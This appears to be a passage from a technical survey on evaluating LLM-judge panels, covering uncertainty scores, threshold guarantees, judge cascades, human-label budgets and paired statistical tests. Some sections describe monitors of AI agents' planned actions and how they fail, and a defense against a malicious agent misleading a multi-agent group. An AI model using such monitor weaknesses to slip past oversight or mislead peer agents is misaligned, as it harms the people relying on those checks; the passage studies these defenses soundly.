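Disagreement can't expose an error that the whole panel makes. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined fact-checking panels of three judges that could label a claim's evidence as conflicting. In 27 cases the evidence did conflict, but the panel chose one side. The vote was unanimous in 14 of them. In the other 13, one judge reported the conflict but was outvoted. Escalating every split vote would have caught only those 13.

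### Looking for unanimous mistakes

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to find doubtful cases that a vote count would miss. Their method, SCUR, uses the probability each judge assigns to its verdict and can also use probabilities from altered prompts. It needs no reference labels.

SCUR starts with a statistical model of how the probabilities arise. If p is the probability that a judge gives to answer A, then

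ln[p/(1 − p)] = a·q + b + δ + κ + noise.

Here q is the panel's shared preference for answer A on this item, a is how strongly this judge follows that preference, and b is this judge's general leaning toward answer A. The last two terms apply only when the prompt has changed, for example with swapped answers or a stricter rubric. The change shifts all judges by δ and this judge by a further κ.

The researchers fitted the model on half of the items. On new items, they predicted each judge's probability from the other judges' responses, then calculated three signals:

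- Preference uncertainty is high when the average predicted probability is close to 0.5.
- Cross-entropy is high when a judge's probability differs from the prediction based on the other judges, or when the judge itself is unsure.
- Perturbation sensitivity is high when the fitted effects of changing the prompt would move the predicted probability a lot.

SCUR converts each signal to a percentile, from 0 to 1, by comparing it with a separate set of unlabeled items. With the three percentiles written as u, c and s, the risk score is

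risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3).

One very high percentile is enough to raise the risk score sharply. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge preferred answer A, but the human rater preferred B. Preference uncertainty and cross-entropy were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48, but sensitivity was near the maximum and the risk score was 0.97.

The table shows how often the majority verdict was wrong, first on all test items and then on the half that each method ranked as safer. Panels had 17 judges on Chatbot Arena and MMLU, six on HaluEval and five on the others.

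| Benchmark | All items | Safer half by SCUR | Safer half by average probability | Safer half by vote split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 25.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 12.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 9.8% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% | 31.1% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% | 19.7% |

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the error rate in the riskier half works out to about 40%. On Chatbot Arena it is about 49%, so the panel's verdicts in that half were hardly better than chance. The safer half of Chatbot Arena still contained 28% of the panel's errors. Some of those errors may be unpredictable, because the reference label is a human preference that another rater might not share.

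SCUR outperforms a simple average of the judges' probabilities by 3.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 1.7 on MMLU and 0.2 on HaluEval. The differences on LLMBar and LLMEval² are less certain because their test sets had only 83 and 40 items.

Ba and colleagues also compared items on which exactly the same judges had voted the same way. A vote count can't separate right from wrong verdicts among these items, so its AUROC is 0.5. The mean AUROC was 0.693 for SCUR and 0.610 for the average probability. Both can do better than a vote count because a unanimous vote can still be close, for example when every judge gives answer A a probability of 0.6.

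The sensitivity signal works in a similar way. It applies the typical effect of each prompt change to the item's estimated preference, rather than counting how many verdicts on the item actually changed, so it tends to be highest near the threshold. SCUR is therefore suited to finding unanimous verdicts with small margins.

Ba and colleagues warn that a low risk score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when judges share systematic errors. In the earlier panel model, q corresponds to the true margin plus the shared bias, d + B, and we can't separate the two using the judges' responses.

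### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A signal of doubt only ranks cases, so deciding how many to accept requires labeled cases. Jung and colleagues show how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority among accepted verdicts. For each possible threshold, the method counts the accepted verdicts in a labeled calibration set that disagree with the human majority, then uses that count to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It starts with a strict threshold and loosens it, stopping before this upper limit exceeds 10%.

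For example, a threshold that accepts 200 calibration cases qualifies only if at most 14 of them are wrong. That is an observed error rate of 7%, three points below the target to allow for luck in the sample. With these settings, the chance of choosing a threshold that misses the target is at most 10%.

The researchers tested this on comparisons of summaries, with 500 calibration cases and 1,000 random divisions of the data. In their cascade, Mistral-7B judged first and sent the cases it was unsure about to GPT-3.5-turbo, which sent the ones it was unsure about to GPT-4-turbo.

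| Method | Coverage | Divisions that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, accepted when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, with observed calibration error below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with guaranteed thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Setting the threshold by the observed error alone missed the target more than half the time. The guaranteed cascade met it much more reliably, with almost the same coverage.

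Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many prompts each judge answers per case. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, the cascade accepted 63.2% of cases and used GPT-4-turbo for only 17.5% of its evaluations. But each judge answered five prompts per case, so the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. With one prompt per judge, it cost about two thirds as much as GPT-4-turbo and accepted 60.9% of cases. Neither cost includes having people judge the remaining cases.

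The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases are a random sample of the kind of cases the system will judge later. It could fail if a new type of question appears or the users change. The researchers tested one such change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage.

Badshah and colleagues use a rule that accepts more cases but gives a weaker guarantee. It would allow 19 errors among 200 accepted calibration cases, compared with 14 under the rule of Jung and colleagues. The rule keeps the error rate within the target on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target. With a 10% target on MT-Bench, the share of verdicts accepted ranged from 25% for the weakest judge to 54% for the strongest.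 On the easier RewardBench, the rule could accept 98% of the verdicts from one judge that was wrong on only 12% of all cases.

Both guarantees apply to comparisons of two answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach to larger sets of answers by first narrowing the candidates, then deciding whether to pick one.

An error rate of 10% among accepted cases can also include a much higher rate near the threshold. A system that accepts 600 cases could be wrong on 4% of the 400 clearest and 22% of the other 200. A developer who cares about borderline cases would have to measure the error rate in the second group separately.

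### Choosing the next judge

A signal of doubt shows when another verdict might help, but not which judge should give it. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) add a judge only if adding its verdict to those the panel already has improves predictions on labeled cases by more than a set amount. Their method then calls some judges on every case, calls others only on certain types of case, and never calls redundant ones.

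On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the best single judge was right 68.2% of the time, and a panel of all seven judges was right 66.9% of the time. The selective policy reached 73.3% with an average of 3.5 judges per case. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the policy stopped after one judge, which was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% for all seven.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a cascade that called the next judge whenever the current one was unsure. On LLMBar, its probabilities were less accurate than the selective policy's, though it made about one fewer call per case. On MATH-500, the cascade did slightly better with about the same number of calls. The selective policy had an advantage on LLMBar because it used information about which subset each case came from, including whether the case was designed to mislead judges. Developers would rarely have that information about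 a new case.

### Light screeners and stronger auditors

*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement among small models to decide when to call a panel of larger ones. The system protects groups of AI agents that solve problems together against a malicious member that tries to mislead the others. It checks the agents whose messages have the most influence on the group.

Three small models, chosen at random, screen each message and answer only "pass" or "escalate". If all three pass the message, it goes through. If any of them escalates it, a panel of stronger auditors reads the message and decides by majority vote.

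The second stage removes most of the screeners' false rejects. With no attack under way, the screeners alone would have wrongly rejected between 10.9% and 12.7% of messages, depending on how the agents were connected. The second stage reduced this to between 1.9% and 3.1%. The complete system added 13.9% to the running time, compared with 48.0% for a defense that used majority voting throughout.

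The second stage can't reduce false accepts in the same way, because the auditors never see a message that all three screeners pass. The researchers calculate that an attacker is unlikely to control every screener, but that calculation doesn't cover honest screeners that make the same mistake. In the earlier arithmetic for three verifiers, correlated errors could raise the false accept rate of a one-rejection rule about tenfold. Better screeners did make the group more accurate. On school mathematics problems with the agents arranged in a chain, the group was right 81.5% of the time with 14-billion-parameter screeners and 74.1% with 4-billion-parameter ones.

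Across four sets of questions, attacks lowered the group's accuracy by an average of 21.4 points and the defense restored 19.8 of them, a recovery rate of 92.5%. These figures measure the accuracy of the group's final answers rather than of each verdict. A wrongly accepted message does no harm if the other agents ignore it, and a wrongly rejected one may not change the answer either. The attackers also had instructions to argue for wrong answers or disrupt the task, so many of their messages were probably far from the threshold. The results don't show how often the screeners or auditors would misjudge a nearly acceptable message.

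### Spending scarce human checks

When people can check only a few verdicts, their labels are more valuable if they also help to correct similar cases. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small set of comparisons that people have checked. It trains a model on these to predict where people would agree with the judge, and spreads that evidence to similar comparisons. It then requests human labels for comparisons that remain uncertain, updates its predictions and repeats the process. Finally, it reverses the verdicts it predicts are wrong.

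The researchers compared AURA with four standard methods of learning from labels, using comparisons of answers to coding questions.

| Judge | Accuracy before correction | AURA | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 67.2%, with about 101 human labels | 63.2%, with 590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 77.7%, with about 279 human labels | 59.2%, with 1,777 |

For GPT-5.4, the gain is about 97 more correct verdicts out of 2,949, or roughly one per human label. For Qwen, it is more than 2,100 out of 8,884, or nearly eight per label. Qwen had many more errors to correct because its verdicts were barely better than guessing. Its result also varied by almost ten points between runs, compared with two for GPT-5.4.

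In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, choosing which comparisons people should check contributed little, and generalizing from their labels to similar comparisons mattered far more. The full method raised accuracy by 3.33 points, and the gain was still 2.80 points when people checked randomly chosen comparisons. Without the generalizing step, accuracy fell to about ten points below the judge's own.

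People also agree less often on the cases that a judge escalates. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts for each comparison in a set from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90.2% of raters chose the majority answer on cases that the cascade accepted, but only 81.5% did so on cases that it declined to judge. One person's verdict is therefore weaker evidence on an escalated case than on a clear one.

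## How to test whether a panel beats a single verifier

On one of Kohli's datasets, a panel of nine judges beat its average member by 4.5 percentage points but its best member by only 0.2. A test's outcome therefore depends heavily on the baseline. It also depends on the cases, the thresholds and the reference labels.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose an exam board wants to know whether a panel of three judges would mark answers better than one verifier. It could run the test like this:

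1. Collect a random sample of answers and add extra borderline ones. In the overall results, weight the borderline answers by their real share.
2. Divide the answers into a development set and a test set, keeping all answers to the same question together.
3. On the development set, choose the panel's members, voting rule and thresholds, and find the best single judge.
4. Give every method the same test answers and the same reference material, and run each method several times. One run of a panel is a complete set of votes.
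5. Let the single judge spend as much as the panel, on repeated votes, longer reasoning or a stronger model.
6. Compare the panel with the average of its members and with the best single judge from step 3.
7. Report false accepts and false rejects, both overall and by margin.

The average member's performance is what the board could expect if it picked a judge without any labeled answers. Comparing the panel with the best judge shows whether the board could get the same gain by choosing one judge well. Kohli's simulated panel of independent judges helps measure shared errors, but it isn't a baseline because nobody could deploy it.

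Finding the best single judge requires data separate from the test set, because luck affects which judge scores highest. Suppose nine judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. On 200 answers, the top judge will score about 83%, and using that figure as the baseline would put the panel at a three-point disadvantage. Trying many panels on the test set and reporting only the best one biases the comparison in the panel's favor.

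In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in the same 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average error was 0.90 points for the best single model and 0.82 for the best trio. But the researchers chose the best of the 560 possible trios on the same records they used to score it, and they describe the gain as an upper bound.

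The published costs also allow a fairer comparison. A trio of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $0.89 per record and Opus alone cost $0.42, so the trio should be compared with the average of two Opus runs, which would cost about the same. The trio would probably still do better, because repeated runs barely helped the largest models.

Removing one judge at a time shows how much each member can affect the result. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 88.9% of verdicts, so the third judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could decide only the other 11.1%. Checking whether it decided them correctly requires reference labels.

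### The paired test and its interval

When two methods judge the same answers, only the answers that exactly one method judges correctly help show which is more accurate. Suppose the exam board gets these results on 1,000 test answers.

| | Verifier right | Verifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel right | 812 | 62 |
| Panel wrong | 38 | 88 |

Of the 1,000 answers, 62 were judged correctly only by the panel and 38 only by the single verifier, so the panel's accuracy is 2.4 percentage points higher. If the two methods were equally accurate, each of these 100 answers would be equally likely to favor either one. Under that assumption, McNemar's exact test gives a 2.1% probability of a split at least as uneven as 62–38.

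The board should also report an interval for the gain. With b answers that only the panel gets right, c that only the verifier gets right and n answers in total, the 95% interval is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

Here the interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 4.4 points. If the board ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples, the interval would run from −0.6 to 5.4 points. Because that range includes zero, the gain would look as if it could be due to chance.

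Five runs on 1,000 answers still give a sample of only 1,000 answers, so the board should first average each method's results over the runs for each answer. It should then use a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 answers at random with replacement, recalculating the gain, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated gains is the confidence interval. If many answers belong to the same question, the board should draw whole questions instead, because a judge that misinterprets a question may misjudge every answer to it.

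Detecting a small gain takes a large sample. If exactly one method is right on 10% of answers and the panel's true gain is two percentage points, the board needs about 2,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting it. The methods will differ more often on borderline answers. If exactly one is right on 30% of those and the true gain is five points, the board needs about 940 borderline answers. If 15% of answers were borderline, a random sample of 2,000 would contain only 300 of them, so the first step adds more.

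Testing several panels or several ranges of margin makes it more likely that at least one will show a gain by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

### Splitting the results by margin

The margins for this split should come from outside the methods under test, for example from human ratings or the size of a planted error. Selecting answers close to the verifier's own threshold would pick out the mistakes it is most likely to make, so the panel would look better than it is. Selecting answers that divided the panel would instead favor the verifier.

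How much weight the close cases deserve depends on what the verdicts are for. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, studied judges that compare texts in pairs to produce a ranking. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which each text has a strength θ and text i beats text j with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

Reversing one verdict changes the data's log-probability by the gap between the two texts' strengths. The effect on the ranking therefore grows with that gap, from very little for nearly equal texts to a lot for very unequal ones.

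Six judges compared pairs drawn from 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. Each judge saw each pair in both orders. The table shows how often each of four judges chose the same text both times, and how well each one's ranking correlated with the teachers'.

| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
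| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

GPT-5.4-nano was more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini on close pairs but ranked the texts less accurately. Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory verdicts on most pairs and still ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4-nano. When the researchers added a set of 200 student essays, ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. These correlations come from only 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

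A developer ranking clearly unequal systems can therefore tolerate many errors on close pairs. An exam board can't, because it passes or fails each candidate separately, and correct verdicts on other answers don't offset an error on a borderline one. Brocai and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more when a leaderboard compares systems of similar quality.

### Rejecting more without judging better

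A judge's accuracy at a single threshold depends on both how well it tells good answers from bad and how readily it rejects answers. In the table below, a verifier's scores follow normal distributions, and good answers score 1.5 standard deviations higher than bad ones on average. The first two rows show this verifier at two thresholds. The third row shows a panel that separates good answers from bad better, with a gap of two standard deviations.

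| | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected | J | Accuracy if 10% of answers are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, lenient threshold | 59.9% | 10.6% | 0.49 | 86.5% |
| Verifier, strict threshold | 89.4% | 40.1% | 0.49 | 62.8% |
| Panel | 77.3% | 10.6% | 0.67 | 88.2% |

J, called informedness or Youden's index, is the share of bad answers rejected minus the share of good answers rejected. It is 0 for a judge that rejects everything, accepts everything or guesses. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by a rescaled version of it, (J + 1)/2.

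The strict threshold catches 50% more bad answers than the lenient one, but the verifier is no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Its accuracy falls by 24 points because most answers are good, and would rise by 24 points if 90% were bad.

Even J varies somewhat along the curve, and this verifier reaches 0.55 at a threshold halfway between the two. It is safer to fix one error rate. The board could set the verifier's threshold on the development set so that it rejects the same share of good answers as the panel, then compare how many bad answers each catches on the test set. When both reject 10.6% of good answers, the panel catches 77.3% of bad answers and the verifier catches 59.9%.

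Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found a case where LLM monitors caught more errors almost entirely because they rejected more plans overall. They tested monitors that read an AI agent's planned actions, such as refunds, before the agent carries them out. For each correct plan, they made a faulty version that differed in one action, then varied how many actions the monitor read at once. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B on plans from an online shop.

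| What the monitor read | Faulty plans rejected | Correct plans rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 |
| Two actions | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 |
| Eight actions | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 |
| Majority of five lengths | 88.5% | 61.3% | 0.27 |
| Any rejection at five lengths | 100% | 100% | 0 |

An evaluator who had only the faulty plans would have chosen eight actions, or either pooled rule, over two actions. The test had only 31 correct plans from the shop, so the rates for correct plans are imprecise. But in a second setting with 200 correct plans, J also peaked at one or two actions for all six monitors.

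To check whether the monitors had merely become stricter, Han and colleagues also had them estimate the probability of an error. On the shop plans, the monitors became worse at ranking faulty plans above correct ones as the plans got longer, so changing the threshold could not fully reverse the loss. In the other setting, most monitors' ranking ability did not clearly change, which suggests that their thresholds had shifted. Much of the problem came from missing information, because a monitor that reads eight unexecuted actions lacks the results of the earlier ones. Supplying those results raised J for eight actions from 0.04 to 0.49.

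Measures of stability have the same weakness as catch rates, since a judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both invariance, the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, and sensitivity, the share that change after an edit that should. Seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. An edit that mattered might change "in this basin" to "in all basins", and human annotators confirmed the direction of each such change.

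At thresholds that kept invariance at 90% or more, the judges' invariance averaged 94.5%, but their sensitivity was only 31.9%. They detected broader claims more often than more confident ones.

Chen and colleagues also prove that one judge can be more sensitive than another at its default threshold and still be less sensitive at every matched level of invariance. Their solution is to ask each judge for a score on a fixed scale and apply a range of thresholds to it, which gives a curve of sensitivity against invariance even for commercial models that don't reveal internal probabilities. A panel can produce a similar curve if the evaluator averages its members' scores or varies the number of rejections needed to fail a case. The researchers also point out that steadier verdicts from an ensemble don't imply greater sensitivity.

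### Reference labels on borderline cases

Majority labels are least reliable on borderline cases, where this comparison matters most. If 60% of qualified examiners would pass an answer, the majority of three randomly chosen examiners will fail it 35% of the time. When labels are wrong that often, and their errors are independent of the judges' errors, a panel that is ten points more accurate than a single verifier will appear only about three points more accurate.

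Collecting more ratings per case makes each label more reliable but leaves less money for labeling other cases. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, with a large enough budget and under certain assumptions, labeling more cases is better than relabeling the same ones. That result applies to estimating an average difference, but sorting cases by how much people disagree requires several ratings of each.

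An evaluator can also compare judges against the full spread of human ratings. If six of ten examiners pass an answer, a judge that gives it a 60% chance of passing matches them better than one that gives it 100%. Panels may do better on this measure. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), the distance between the models' labels and the spread of human labels was 0.49 for an ensemble and 0.57–0.59 for individual models, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

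Part of the spread can come from people weighing the same agreed facts differently, as with the missing citation in exam answer C1. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), people rated 21 items chosen to show disagreement. Pairs of raters agreed on the overall preference 57.6% of the time but on individual attributes 92.8% of the time. Labeling the attributes separately would give an evaluator labels that raters mostly agree on for part of such a case.

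When raters must choose one label, their answers don't show who would have accepted either, and no later calculation can recover this. Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. The data will show 20% for "toxic" if the raters who accept either label always pick "not toxic", and 50% if they always pick "toxic". A moderator who wants to remove every comment that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic would need to know about these raters, because including them brings the share to 50%.

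Guerdan and colleagues found that judges also resolve such cases differently, so a judge can disagree with people's forced choices even when it accepts the same set of answers they do. On one toxicity task, forced choices made Claude 3.5 Sonnet look like the best of eight judges and Mistral Small the second worst, although Mistral Small was best at the actual filtering decision. In the final version of the study, with 11 tasks and nine models, they report that forced-choice measures could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected.

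These results rest partly on simulation because the researchers had people's forced choices but didn't know which other answers those people would have accepted. They tried a range of assumptions about those answers, based on the models' behavior. For evaluators who already have forced-choice labels, the researchers suggest asking raters for both a forced choice and all the answers they would accept on a small subset of items. In their tests, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete data.

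Planted errors avoid disputed labels because the evaluator knows what changed. Han and colleagues ran each faulty action in a copy of the shop's database to make sure the software would accept it and only the monitor could catch it. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and they can't show who is right about C1, where the examiners dispute the standard itself.

Surface features can also predict the labels. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that used only the form of two answers, such as their length. These matched 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A panel could beat a single verifier on such data by relying more on length, so an evaluator should also test a length-only rule as a baseline.

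Models can't safely supply the missing labels. Apollo Research's reference scores came from a multi-stage pipeline of several LLMs. The scores matched the researchers' own view in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand, but the researchers warn that a judge scores well by agreeing with the pipeline. This may favor ensembles because they resemble the pipeline. Agreement between judges can't replace the labels either. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), agreement rose from 79.1% to 92.6% when the judges weren't given the reference answers, because the prompt made their verdicts more alike.

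### Reliability coefficients that hide errors near a pass mark

Some evaluators use reliability statistics from educational testing that don't require reference labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of these statistics. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 constructed answers to science questions against checklists of ten elements, and Zhu knew which elements each answer contained. The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the missing elements and overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

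The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures how consistently the elements of a checklist rank the answers:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/V],

where K is the number of elements, pⱼ is the share of answers credited with element j, and V is the variance of the total marks. The formula contains neither a pass mark nor the correct verdicts. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for perfectly correct ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

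The dependability index, Φ(λ), does include the pass mark, λ:

Φ(λ) = [Vₜ + (m − λ)²] / [Vₜ + (m − λ)² + Vₑ],

where Vₜ is the variance of the answers' true marks, m is their average and Vₑ is the error variance. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer's result matches the result it would get from a much larger checklist. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, so a reader can mistake either for the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions.

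| Pass mark | Judge's decisions that were correct | Φ(λ): judge | Φ(λ): perfect marking | Livingston–Lewis: judge | Livingston–Lewis: perfect marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

At pass marks of 4 and 5, the judge gets higher coefficients than perfect marking does. For Φ(λ), this is because the judge is lenient: its errors raised the average mark from about 5.4 to 5.9, and Φ(λ) increases as the average moves further from the pass mark. The coefficient can therefore be higher even when an error lifts a failing answer just over the pass mark.

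The judge was wrong on 4.7% of individual elements but on 10% of decisions at a pass mark of 6. Neither the three coefficients nor the correlation of 0.92 between its total marks and the correct ones shows this. Zhu recommends publishing false accept and false reject rates for each line of the checklist. In this test, five of 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. Where correct labels exist, calculating each coefficient on them as well shows what a marker who made no errors would score.

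The experiment used one judge and only 13 questions, so its error rates may not apply elsewhere. The objection to the coefficients doesn't depend on those rates, because data from one judge with one prompt can't separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers.

### Correcting an observed pass rate

Rearranging the equation that Jain and colleagues used for acceptance rates gives a correction for the share of answers that a verifier passes, if the evaluator knows its error rates. If q is the observed pass rate, a is the false accept rate and r is the false reject rate, then

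true share of good answers = (q − a) / (1 − a − r).

Suppose a verifier accepts 15% of wrong answers (a) and rejects 5% of correct ones (r), and it passes 63% of a new model's answers. The corrected estimate of the share that are correct is (0.63 − 0.15)/0.80, or 60%.

The uncertainty comes mainly from the human labels used to estimate a and r. If the evaluator measured each rate on 100 labeled answers and ran the verifier on 10,000 new ones, the 95% margin of error would be about 4.9 points. If people checked 200 of the new answers directly instead, the margin would be 6.8 points, so using the verifier is more precise. With a false accept rate of 40%, the corrected estimate's margin would be 8.5 points, and direct checking would be better. Running the verifier on more answers would barely narrow that margin. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at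 least 200 expert labels because the corrections it tested became unstable with fewer.

Borderline cases can also make the formula wrong, since it assumes the verifier's error rates stay the same for the new model. If the new model's bad answers are more plausible and the verifier accepts 25% of them, it will pass 67% of all answers, and the formula will correct this to 65% when the true figure is 60%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces this problem by letting the error rates differ between groups of cases.

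### How many human labels a judge can save

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to eight models, each checking the other seven. They calculated how many human labels the corrected estimate would need to be as precise as direct checking. The correction saved labels for only six of the 56 pairs on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images.

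The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 checked Llama-3.1-8B, where direct checking would have needed 1.45 times as many labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked GPT-5.5, its verdicts were 84% accurate, but the method needed four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so accepting every answer would have been nearly as accurate as Sonnet's verdicts.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume unlimited free verdicts and no cost for finding right and wrong answers to label. When the researchers included the price of the verdicts, each of the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55.

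Choi and colleagues found that the confidence models report in their own answers helped more reliably. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by confidence and drew a random sample from each group in proportion to the group's size. They then simulated human checks by grading the samples with the benchmark's answer key. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Grouping helps even when the confidence is badly calibrated, as long as the groups differ in accuracy.

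A better way of combining labels and verdicts never does worse than direct checking in theory. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied a method that starts with the judge's pass rate on many answers and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a labeled sample. It then mixes this estimate with the plain average of the human labels, giving the judge less weight the less useful it is. The number of labels needed falls by a factor of at most

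1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

If the evaluated model is right 90% of the time, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of both its good and its bad answers, then ρ² is 0.39, and about 610 labels combined with the judge's verdicts can give as precise an estimate as 1,000 labels alone. A judge that accepts everything also agrees with 90% of the labels, but its ρ is zero, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

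Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's agreement with the labels is no higher than the evaluated model's own accuracy. Such a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

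Without correction for the judge's errors, high agreement with the labels doesn't guarantee the right ranking of models. A judge that agrees with 90% of the labels can overstate one model's pass rate by ten points and understate another's by ten, so only a measured gap above 20 points guarantees that the higher-scoring model is better. The ranking reverses in the extreme case where several models correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the judge answers correctly. Each additional correct answer then contradicts the judge and lowers the model's score.

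The same formula gives the savings from replacing a verifier with a panel. In the example, a panel that raised ρ² from 0.39 to 0.50 would reduce the labels needed from 610 to 500, saving $220 at $2 per label. But if the panel cost two cents more per answer and the evaluator ran it on 20,000 answers, the extra verdicts would cost $400.
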